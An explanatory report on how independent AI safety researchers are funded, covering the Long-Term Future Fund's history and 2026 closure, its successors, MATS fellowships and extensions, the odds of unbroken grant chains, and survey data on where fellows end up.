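# Short-term grants and serial fellowships for independent AI safety researchers, compared with the academic postdoc

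## What is an independent AI safety researcher, and who pays for the work?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of designing systems that do what their users intend. Some researchers run experiments on machine-learning models, for instance to learn how a model arrives at its answers (interpretability) or to measure which dangerous tasks it can carry out. Others work on theory or on AI governance, the laws and institutions that could keep powerful systems in check. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, describes three ways to do such work: take a job at a company or nonprofit, study or work at a university, or do research independently.

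An independent AI safety researcher works full time without an employer, usually self-employed and living on grants. Researchers typically start with a fellowship of about three months, extend it, and then move through a series of grants lasting six to twelve months each, with a new application for every one. The closest familiar arrangement is the postdoc, a temporary research job that scientists hold between a doctorate and a permanent post.

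### What independence means in practice

Independent researchers have no line manager. They pick the question, decide when an approach has failed and choose where to publish. Nobody is responsible for reading their drafts or noticing when a project has stalled. They also have to find for themselves what a laboratory or university provides to its staff, such as colleagues, a desk and the computing power to run experiments on large models.

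Independent researchers also lack an employer's benefits. The *Overview* puts the cost of payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement contributions at about 30 per cent on top of an employee's gross salary. A grant of $100,000 is therefore equivalent to a salary of about $77,000, and the researcher must also pay for an office, travel and computing. With those included, the survey's rule of thumb is that an employee costs an organisation twice the gross salary. This rule is rough because it is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, whose total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. The loss to an individual also depends on the country, because health care costs differ between, for example, London and California.

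To funders, "independent" can also mean independent of the AI companies. These companies pay for a large share of technical safety research through their own safety teams, and someone who hopes to join such a team has a reason to keep quiet about the company's faults. In late 2024 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that made small grants to individuals, argued that the field needs technical researchers outside the companies for this reason. They conceded that one small fund could not come close to providing a sufficient counterweight. Their argument is plausible, but grants create a similar problem, because a researcher who needs new money within the year has a reason not to annoy the few people who decide on it.

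### Grants, fellowships, extensions and jobs

People in the field use "grant" and "fellowship" loosely. The arrangements differ in who chooses the topic, who supervises the work and how long the money lasts.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the topic | Who supervises | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term grant | The researcher, in a proposal that the funder accepts or rejects | Nobody from day to day | Usually six to twelve months |
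| Fellowship | Fellow and mentor, as a rule within the mentor's own area | The mentor | A fixed term, often about three months |
| Extension | The fellow, usually to carry on the fellowship project | Often the same mentor, less closely | Usually four to twelve months |
| Salaried job | The employer, with more or less say for the employee | A line manager | Until one side ends it |

A short-term grant covers one person's living costs and research, and little else. A fellowship pays a stipend and adds a mentor, a group of peers and often an office. MATS, the most frequently cited example, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks, and only some fellows receive an extension.

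A grant chain is two or more of these awards held one after another. A renewal is a new award that continues the work of one that is ending, and the researcher has to compete for it like any other award. Runway is how long a researcher can keep working on the money they have. If it runs out before the next award begins, the researcher enters a funding gap, a period between awards with no research income. The chance of a gap depends partly on the funding bar, the quality a proposal must reach for a funder to support it. The bar rises when money is short, so the same proposal can succeed one year and fail the next. A researcher is in a holding pattern if they keep taking temporary positions because the permanent one they want is not open to them.

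### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

For most of the field's recent history, the LTFF was the obvious place for an individual to ask for a grant. It was one of the funds of EA Funds, which collects donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Specialist managers then give the donations away. The team behind the LTFF's successor counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or less than $43,000 per grant on average.

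Grants of this size were hard to get elsewhere. In the *Overview*'s data, which run to January 2025, the median AI safety grant was $25,000 at the LTFF, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Large funders mostly paid organisations, and many set minimums in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The LTFF's managers estimated in 2024 that a year of one person's work cost roughly $100,000 in stipend. At that rate the median LTFF grant would have covered three months, but the median is a poor guide to how long research grants lasted because the fund also paid for much besides full-time research. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*, which announced that the LTFF would accept applications all year round, mentions student scholarships, career exploration and top-ups for poorly paid academics, in amounts from $1,000 to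 $500,000.

The managers worked part time, partly by design. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their working hours on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do, such as technical research, policy or running an organisation. Outsiders saw little of how the managers reached decisions, and a departing chair acknowledged in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had little insight into the fund's operations at the time.

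The LTFF itself got about 40 per cent of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations, according to the *Overview*. EA Funds later set out to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, partly to make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on a single funder and people more willing to disagree with that funder. It announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that the LTFF's chair would step down and that it was unlikely to let anyone chair one of its funds while working at Open Philanthropy.

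People seriously discussed closing the LTFF and passing its main functions to another organisation in January 2022, well before it closed. Nearly three years later, the fund was still running and many of the proposed replacements had not appeared. Its managers argued that no other organisation did all of its jobs at scale. They wanted well over $1 million a year to keep going, and expected other funders to take over parts of the work at best.

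The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was announced on 11 August 2026. According to the dates in EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), EA Funds launched a successor the same day. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* confirms the closure. The Risks and Resilience Fund had relied since 2023 on two outside grantmakers, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both are closing.

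Parikh gave several reasons, stressing that he did not speak for every manager. When the LTFF began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. He doubted that full-time grantmaking would suit him and his colleagues, because people who do nothing else lose touch with the work and find it hard to form deep views of their own. The managers also had other projects they thought more valuable, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started a new funding platform.

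His remaining reason directly concerns independent researchers. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh were legally complex, and he named those to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy advocacy. They took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Grants to individuals are difficult because a charity can rely on the legal status of another registered charity it pays, but if it pays a private person it has to establish for itself that the work is charitable. Parikh found that he had begun to let the Centre's constraints influence which grants he would consider. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

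This is evidence that a grant to one person is expensive to make relative to its size, but not that charities must stop making such grants. Parikh called the matter one of preference and said these grants stay within the new fund's scope while EA Funds works on the paperwork. He did not blame a lack of money, and the fund had about $3.7 million left, a little over half of the $6.67 million it had granted in 2023.

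The managers split that balance. About $2.8 million goes to existing applicants and other projects of the kind the LTFF used to support. The old managers still decide on these grants, and they expected to pay out most of the money through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so is a seed grant for the successor fund. Because Habryka runs the platform and had been an LTFF manager, Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution. A commenter under Parikh's post replied that fees were a smaller worry than personal ties, since the field is so small that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

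### What an individual can apply to in late 2026

The Transformative AI Fund is the LTFF's direct successor. It has a new name because Parikh thought the old fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, who were leaving. Lowe Lundin heads it full time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page invites individuals to apply at any time for grants that are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. At $100,000 a year, a typical grant would pay for between about five weeks and eighteen months of one person's work. The fund started with about $1 million, enough to pay ten people for a year at that rate if it funded nothing else, and it is raising more. Lundin has promised quick answers but won't commit to a specific response time until the team can meet it. Lundin has also promised a first quarterly report, with figures on how the fund is doing, before the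 end of 2026.

Independent researchers are eligible for the new fund, but they are not quite the applicants its founders have in mind. The founders argue that the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and research programmes for developing people, but too few organisations to employ them. They want to fund early-stage work, where a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project runs at all. A researcher who wants a third year on the same problem may find it harder to describe the work that way. The fund's first grants will show how much weight it gives to work being early-stage.

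Lightcone Commons is larger and has no endowment of its own. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, and brings together donors, applicants and paid evaluators, who receive 2 per cent of the money donated on their advice. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), each evaluator ranks projects by funding priority and says how much each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Donors make the same kind of list, but they can also include evaluators, so that someone whose judgement they trust allocates part of their budget.

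Software then calculates how much each donor pays. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose a donor with $2 million to give would support a researcher up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million would go up to $150,000. The $2 million donor pays about $67,000 of the first $100,000, and the other donor pays the remaining $33,000 and all of the last $50,000. Because nobody has a veto, a proposal that most evaluators think is weak can still get money if one trusted evaluator ranks it highly, which should help people with unusual research agendas.

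Individuals in most countries may apply, using a form with four required parts. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page, staff decide whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship, meaning that an existing charity takes legal responsibility for the money. Payments to Russia and India are close to impossible, according to the same page.

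At launch, Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with a new round about every three months. His provisional list of pledges totals roughly $24 million. It includes $10 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, about $5 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and about $2 million from the LTFF. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had published a report on what the first round funded. The $15 million to $25 million is a forecast from before the round and covers organisations as well as individuals, so it doesn't measure what independent researchers receive.

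Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October. A researcher who applied on 24 August could expect an answer around 23 January 2027, five months later, and donors then have up to two months to send the money. Someone whose grant ends in December would therefore have a funding gap even if the application succeeded. Lightcone cites an average of more than six months for charitable grant applications generally, so it may still be quicker than the alternatives. For urgent cases, donors can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round funds the same project, the first part of that award repays the advance.

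Manifund, a crowdfunding site, funds projects without a committee. Applicants post a proposal, and anyone can contribute, including regrantors, who spend budgets from larger donors as they see fit. A single regrantor can decide whether a project is funded. When Apart Research, an organisation that trains new AI safety researchers, appealed for money to keep going beyond June 2025, it raised $135,000, of which $100,000 came from one regrantor, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, according to Manifund. The LTFF's managers saw drawbacks to Manifund in 2024, because no one with money had to look at a given proposal and applicants had to make their case in public.

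Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly funds organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. Coefficient Giving also supports individuals through career funding. The *Overview* records grants to people who want to move into AI safety, a narrower purpose than paying an established independent researcher to continue.

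Some other sources support research but don't cover living costs. In August 2026, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines, 2026) offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for training models. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that accept correction from people, partly through prizes for research already done. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in such prizes after $27,000 in July, shared among about two dozen researchers. The largest prize that he describes in detail, $14,000, would cover less than two months at the LTFF's rate. Because prizes come after the work is done, researchers need other money to live on while doing it. Harms also plans small grants through Lightcone Commons.

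This list has more funders than separate sources of money. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which used to supply much of the LTFF's budget, and he has also pledged money to Lightcone Commons. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and together the two men account for more than 60 per cent of the Commons' first-round pledges. The Transformative AI Fund started with money from the LTFF. Because the funds evaluate applications separately, an applicant rejected by one may still be accepted by another, but a change of mind by either donor would affect several funds at once. The loss of a single backer has already closed one fund, the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and shut that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Some recipients were left exposed to clawbacks, legal demands to return money already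 paid.

Funding may grow far larger, because employees of AI companies hold shares that they could donate. Stan estimates that this could provide $40 billion a year, depending on two stock-market listings. The Transformative AI Fund's founders are planning for such an influx, which is partly why they want new organisations in place to use it.

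## How does one fellowship or grant lead to the next?

Most public information about how one fellowship or grant leads to the next comes from MATS, which publishes its terms and surveys its fellows, and the LTFF, which published lists of its grants. Different people decide at each step, from admission to renewal, and the researcher needs more finished work to show each time.

### Admission and the main programme

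Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort closed on 6 September 2026, with offers due in early to mid-November and a start on 19 January. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes two stages. Applicants first choose tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Depending on the stream, they may also have interviews, work tests or coding assessments, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant one offer. MATS does not require earlier experience in AI safety, so good test results and references can get a newcomer in.

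MATS fellows in winter 2027 get $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over twelve weeks, plus housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend plus $12,000 for computing for its twelve-week summer 2026 programme.

MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff helps them plan the project and deal with obstacles. Midway through, fellows submit a research plan. In earlier cohorts, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, the plan had to explain what danger the project addressed, how the work would reduce it and what the fellow would produce. Grantmakers want to know much the same things, and research managers also help fellows apply for grants.

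Ten or twelve weeks is usually too short to finish a research project. When MATS asked scholars why they had joined its spring 2024 extension, almost all said they wanted to continue their research. They generally felt they had just begun to build momentum and were far from having publishable results.

### The extension, before and after MATS arranged the money

The spring 2024 extension ran from 1 April to 25 July. Fifty scholars applied and MATS accepted 36. To get in, applicants needed an endorsement from their mentor, a research plan that MATS alumni and outside contractors rated highly, and their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS provided research managers, office access and some continued mentoring, but scholars had to find their own income. Those who used the London office received individual invoices for it.

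This meant applying for a grant in the middle of the main programme. The winter 2024–25 programme ran from 6 January to 14 March, with the research plan due about a month in. The LTFF's median reply time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. At that pace, a scholar who wanted an answer by the last day would have had to apply by about 13 February, roughly a week after the plan was due.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists grants made to such scholars between January 2022 and April 2023. Matt MacDermott got $24,000 for a three-month extension, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi got $32,000 for four months. Nicky Pochinkov got $50,000 and Jeremy Gillen got $40,000, each to continue their MATS research for six months. These four grants come to about $6,700 to $8,300 a month.

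MATS now arranges funding for extensions itself. Its summer 2026 offer included a fully funded extension of six to twelve months, which about 75 per cent of fellows enter. For winter 2027, MATS lists an extension stipend of $7,680 a month, close to what the LTFF used to pay, and also covers computing. To get an extension, fellows still need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS accepts roughly 80 per cent of extension applicants. If both percentages held for the same cohort, more than nine in ten fellows would be applying.

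The change removes the risk that a scholar convinces a mentor and MATS but then fails to convince a funder. It also spares fellows a grant application halfway through a short project. They still have to find independent funding or a job eventually, but later than before. A scholar in the spring 2024 extension needed new money six to seven months after starting MATS. A current fellow has twelve weeks in the main programme, a break of about two weeks and an extension of six to twelve months, so the money runs out roughly nine to fifteen months after the start. By then the fellow should have more finished work to show.

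Many fellows will reach that point at about the same time. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 places. If 75 per cent of those fellows took an extension, about 90 people will need a job or another award between roughly March and September 2027. They also depend more on MATS than earlier fellows did, because they could lose their mentoring, office and income together if the programme ran short of money.

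In 2024, 16 scholars answered a survey near the end of the MATS extension. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them raised concerns about funding and stability, and a smaller number wondered whether applying to MATS again was their best realistic option.

### Applying for a first independent grant

John Wentworth, an independent researcher whom the LTFF had funded several times, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that each of his grant applications took about a day to write and that decisions typically came in about a month.

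Writing the application took only a day because most of the work came earlier. Wentworth expected applicants to have read widely, settled on a research strategy, published a few posts about it and perhaps revised it after criticism. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019. He had tried other things during that year, and he guessed that someone with his background who knew what they wanted could prepare in a few months. Applicants need savings or other income to live on while they prepare.

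Wentworth also summarised how Oliver Habryka, then one of the LTFF's managers, thought applicants became credible. There were three ways:

- The application itself shows that the applicant understands the alignment problem and has a serious strategy. Few applications manage this.
- Someone whom the fund managers know and trust recommends the applicant.
- The applicant has published work online, such as posts on LessWrong, that shows the same understanding and strategy.

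Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on published work. A fellowship makes the other routes easier, because the mentor can serve as a reference and the fellow has practised writing a research plan. For example, four MATS scholars asked the LTFF for $167,480 to spend another six months extending a paper on detecting whether a language model represents a statement as true. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, found their ideas reasonable but not amazing and noted that none of them had an established research record. Strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, who co-wrote the paper, made him much keener, and the fund made the grant.

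Wentworth's account describes a good period for applicants. In 2021 the LTFF was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund, and he guessed that a large majority of people would get funded if they could clearly explain the field's most important problems and how they meant to solve them. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. Wentworth also knew some of the people making the decisions and had succeeded himself, so his experience was probably smoother than most.

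Managers also considered what applicants would do without a grant. When Joseph Bloom applied for $50,000 to continue six months of interpretability research, Larsen encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations as well, because he thought people were generally more productive there. Those jobs were competitive, and Larsen thought it would be great to pay Bloom to work independently if nobody hired him.

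Adam Gleave, another LTFF manager, had reasoned similarly in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). He set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He supported a $60,000 grant for a year of Adam Shimi's work because Shimi had research experience from his PhD, spoke to an established alignment researcher for about an hour a week, and wanted a job at an organisation but was struggling to find one during the pandemic. In both cases, the manager funded independent research partly because a job was not available yet.

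### How often the LTFF said yes, and how long it took

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications and 50 per cent of those it fully evaluated, which implies that it rejected about a quarter without a full evaluation.

The acceptance rate is a poor guide to an established researcher's chances. It covers requests ranging from $745 to take part in a machine-learning course to $401,537 for a new academic group at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also combines first applications with renewals, which probably did better. A former manager, commenting under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, wrote that managers had little time and relied heavily on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. That favors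 someone who has already had several awards over an equally able newcomer.

The median response time was 29 days, which matches Wentworth's experience. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which suggests that some applicants waited far longer than most. Asya Bergal, the departing chair, admitted that the fund had taken a very long time on a few applications and could not reliably answer urgent ones in time. Monthly applications had risen from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, while most managers worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. In public comments, one applicant described waiting four months and getting no response to emails.

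Not knowing when a grant decision will come can be worse than a long wait. An applicant for AI safety grants argues in *Uncommon career advice* that it is better to expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than to expect it in 30 and get it in 35. A researcher who can count on an answer within 90 days can apply 90 days before their money runs out. Publishing an average response time does not solve the problem, because an applicant who has waited longer than the average still doesn't know whether the answer is late or when to send a reminder.

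The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may not be faster at first. EA Funds has warned that the new fund will take longer to respond in its early months than it eventually hopes to. It also acknowledges that people who can't get funding in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job. Applicants who were waiting for the LTFF when it closed did not have to start again, and the LTFF's managers also forwarded their applications to Lightcone Commons with their permission.

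### How the LTFF set stipends

The LTFF's rule of thumb was to pay about 70 per cent of what a grantee would earn in industry. Caleb Parikh describes the process in an appendix to Bergal and colleagues' report. The fund manager estimated the industry salary for similar work where the grantee would be living, then compared 70 per cent of it with the applicant's request. If the two were close, the applicant got the amount requested. If not, the manager considered adjusting it, and was more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and Parikh, as director of EA Funds, then reviewed the amount.

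Habryka, who used the same rule, gave two reasons for the 30 per cent discount. If stipends were much lower, many talented people would go into industry instead. If they were much higher, the fund would attract people who wanted easy money with little supervision.

He also thought that self-employed people should get about 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover costs that an employer would otherwise pay. It is not clear how the managers combined this with the discount. If they added it after applying the discount, a researcher who could earn $200,000 in industry would start from $140,000 and receive between $168,000 and $196,000. After paying those costs, the researcher would still take home much less than a colleague in industry.

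Actual grants were often much smaller. Six-month stipends for one person's AI safety research or training ranged from $6,000 to $70,000. The $6,000 stipend went to someone who also planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires. Location and experience explain some of this range. Managers were less likely to raise a request than to cut one, so people who asked for too little probably often received too little.

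### A chain of grants: Alexander Turner

A funder's support for a researcher can grow. The LTFF, for example, approved five grants to Alexander Turner or his team between 2020 and 2023.

| Year | What the grant was for | Amount | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | When and why AI designs would seek power over their environment | $30,000 | Research grant |
| 2021 | A formal account of how AI systems could avoid harmful side effects | $30,000 | Research grant |
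| 2022 | Twelve months as a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $31,500 | Supplement to his fellowship stipend |
| 2023 | Steering vectors, a way to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal calculations | $115,411 | Stipends, travel and office space for a team of five |
| 2023 | Shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values, and interpretability | $220,000 | Full-time stipend for one year |

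The LTFF labelled only the 2022 grant a supplement. The fund had approved the $220,000 grant, by far the largest to Turner himself, but had not yet paid it when Bergal and colleagues published their report. Habryka described this grant as covering Turner's full-time stipend "this time", which suggests that the earlier grants had not. Turner's case is therefore evidence of repeated support from one funder, but it doesn't show that he lived on LTFF grants for four years.

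Habryka's reasons for the $220,000 grant also show what can persuade a funder to renew. He disagreed quite strongly with the research directions Turner kept choosing, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because the work was high quality and had produced more insight than he expected. He especially wanted to reward research that showed he had been at least partly wrong. A record like this takes time to build, which puts researchers at a disadvantage if they have to seek a first renewal after only a few months.

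Other entries in the LTFF's list look more like the typical chain. Logan Smith received $40,000 in January 2022 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, then another $40,000 in September for six months of continued work on shard theory. Lucius Bushnaq and two others received $125,000 in May 2022 to study why neural networks develop separate modules. In January 2023 the fund approved $72,560 for two people to work on the same subject for six months. The list gives only decision dates, so it doesn't show whether any of them had a funding gap. The LTFF sometimes paid specifically to cover gaps. In March 2023 it gave an anonymous applicant $12,000 for two months of living expenses before starting at a think tank in the United States.

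### What are the odds of three unbroken years?

A simple calculation shows how much the length of each grant matters. Suppose a researcher already has a grant, wants to work for three years without a break, and has a 0.8 probability of winning each renewal. Suppose also that the results are independent and a single rejection causes a gap. The probability is illustrative, because the LTFF's published acceptance rates don't separate renewals from first applications.

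| | Six-month grants | Twelve-month grants |
|---|---|---|
| Grants needed for three years | 6 | 3 |
| Renewals needed | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of winning every renewal | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Share of each grant inside a three-month renewal window | 50% | 25% |
| Time to produce results before applying again | 3 months | 9 months |

With six-month grants, even a researcher who has an 80% chance of winning each renewal has only about a 33% chance of avoiding a gap. With twelve-month grants, that chance rises to 64%. To match it with six-month grants, the researcher would need about a 91% chance of winning each renewal.

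A researcher can improve the odds by applying to several funders at once. If two funders each approved an application with probability 0.8, independently of each other, the chance of getting at least one grant would be 0.96 in each round, and the chance of five successes in a row would rise to about 0.82. But AI safety funders are not independent, since several rely on the same donors. Renewals are not independent either, since someone who has won three grants probably has a better than average chance of winning a fourth.

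The three-month renewal window is the period between applying for the next grant and the end of the current one. If Wentworth's estimate is right, the application takes about a day, and researchers can keep working while they wait. But for half of every six-month grant they don't know whether they will have an income when it ends, and many would sensibly spend some of that time looking for a job. The LTFF's median response time is 29 days, so the window could shrink to about a month, or 17 per cent of a six-month grant and 8 per cent of a twelve-month one. Few people could safely plan on the median, though, since half of applicants wait longer.

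Having to apply before a grant ends also limits the results a researcher can show. Someone who applies three months before the end of a six-month grant has only three months of new results, about the length of the MATS main programme. An applicant who just misses a deadline at Lightcone Commons can wait five months for an answer, so the same researcher might have to apply there after only one month.

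## How many researchers go through several short awards, and where do they end up?

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found that 139 of 647 AI safety fellows (21.5 per cent) had done more than one fellowship. He used the LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine programmes, which he picked because he thought they could lead directly to a job. Eighty participants (12.4 per cent of the sample) had done another fellowship earlier, and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one afterwards.

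The rates vary considerably between programmes. Most of the nine focus on research, while Talos, which works on European AI policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, give more priority to placing people in jobs.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
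| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The rows add up to 665 rather than 647, probably because some people attended two of the nine programmes. The totals also suggest that a few people did three or more fellowships. The 80 and the 72 add up to 152, which is 13 more than the 139 people who did another fellowship, so at least 13 people must appear in both columns. But some of them may have done only two fellowships, if Clay's total counts a person who went from ERA to MATS both as an ERA fellow with a later fellowship and as a MATS fellow with an earlier one.

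Clay was surprised that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, since none of the nine is designed to be much more senior than most of the others, and he thought this did not seem very efficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship provides money and mentoring for a career change, which will take some people three months and others six. The figures for ERA and MATS fit this explanation fairly well. ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, and Clay suggests that ERA may come earlier in a career and feed other programmes. He found 13 links between ERA and GovAI, and six between ERA and MATS. Someone who moves from ERA to MATS has probably made progress. The explanation is less convincing for people who need a third or fourth award, and Clay's table does not show how many do.

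### What the count of fellowships leaves out

Clay could only include people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thinks fellows are much less likely to list the less competitive programmes. His data also include people who were still in a fellowship or had only just finished one. These people had little or no time to start another, so the share who eventually do so will be higher than 11.1 per cent.

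However, some of the "other fellowships" did not cover living costs. The strongest links to MATS include 13 with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are mostly part-time research programmes, and ARENA is a short course in machine-learning engineering. A student who did SPAR in the evenings and MATS the following summer counts towards the 139 despite never living on two awards in a row.

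Clay did not count extensions or grants, which matters most for MATS. Three-quarters of MATS fellows go on to an extension, and so already have consecutive awards. MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend with the programme. The 6.9 per cent in the table counts only MATS fellows who moved to a different fellowship, so it is a poor measure of how many live on consecutive awards.

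The LTFF's published grants are the obvious place to look for people who stayed on grants for longer. Several names appear more than once, including Alexander Turner and Logan Smith. Counting the repeats would give a minimum number of repeat grantees, since some grantees are anonymous and some grants went to teams. It wouldn't show how long people stayed in independent research, because the only dates available are those of the grant decisions. A researcher might spend the time between two LTFF grants on a fellowship, on another funder's money or without any income, and the list would look the same in each case. When a name stops appearing, the researcher may have found a job, started a PhD, switched to a different funder or given up.

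Changes in who pays would also distort such a count over time. A scholar who received an LTFF grant for a MATS extension and later an independent grant from the fund would appear twice. Now that MATS pays for extensions itself, a later scholar with the same career would appear only once, so repeat grants would seem to have become rarer.

### Where MATS alumni go

MATS has published more about its alumni than the other programmes in Clay's data. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46 per cent) replied. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on making AI more capable.

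Fifty-four per cent of respondents had applied for at least one job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer. But 39 per cent of alumni said job recommendations would still be useful, and 46 per cent wanted more connections to research collaborators.

The low response rate makes the share of alumni doing independent research very uncertain. The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total, and 21 of the respondents (29 per cent) were independent. The true share would be 13 per cent if none of the other 85 alumni were doing independent research, and 68 per cent if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range cannot be narrowed from the survey alone.

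People who have left AI safety have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the combined 78 per cent who were working on alignment in some way is probably too high. The effect of non-response on the split between employees and independent researchers is harder to guess. Independent researchers rely more on MATS for contacts, so they may have been keener to reply, but those who had run out of money may not have wanted to report it.

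The survey category also covers very different situations. Someone "conducting alignment research independently" could have a twelve-month grant, be living on savings, or be filling the weeks before a job starts. One respondent had just finished an introductory fellowship and was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, which looks like the kind of sequence Clay tried to count. Not all of the 29 per cent were waiting for something better. MATS used to list applying to the LTFF or Open Philanthropy as an independent researcher among the next steps it wanted fellows to take, alongside joining an alignment team, going into academia and founding an organisation.

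MATS also did a smaller follow-up of scholars whose funding had ended. In December 2024, about five months after its spring 2024 extension, it had information on 18 of the 36 scholars. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had no paid work and one had co-founded a research organisation. MATS also reports that 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations and about 17 per cent at established organisations, which would be one person and three people. The larger figure may include work outside safety, since one scholar had taken a technical job unrelated to safety at a frontier AI company, one of the firms that build the most capable models.

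These results were far from what the scholars had hoped for. In a survey near the end of the extension, about 43 per cent of the 16 respondents named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice, and many wanted to join a frontier company. MATS could not identify anyone who had planned to join a frontier company and clearly succeeded within five months. It attributed the three scholars' lack of work partly to its own failure to prepare them for life after the programme. It also found that some scholars had no backup plan and others lacked the skills or experience that employers wanted. The proportions are very rough because, with only 18 people, one person changes a category by almost six percentage points.

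Newer figures are more favourable but harder to interpret. When it recruited for its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80 per cent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS had trained a little over 450 researchers by then, which suggests that at least two in five had found work at such organisations. Ten per cent of the pre-2025 alumni had co-founded start-ups in the field.

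The MATS notice for autumn 2026 repeats the figure of 80 per cent working on AI safety, again only for people who graduated before 2025. This excludes the fellows from 2025 and 2026, when extensions grew longer and many more programmes were training researchers. The figure also counts everyone who works on AI safety together, so it doesn't separate people with a salary from those on their third grant.

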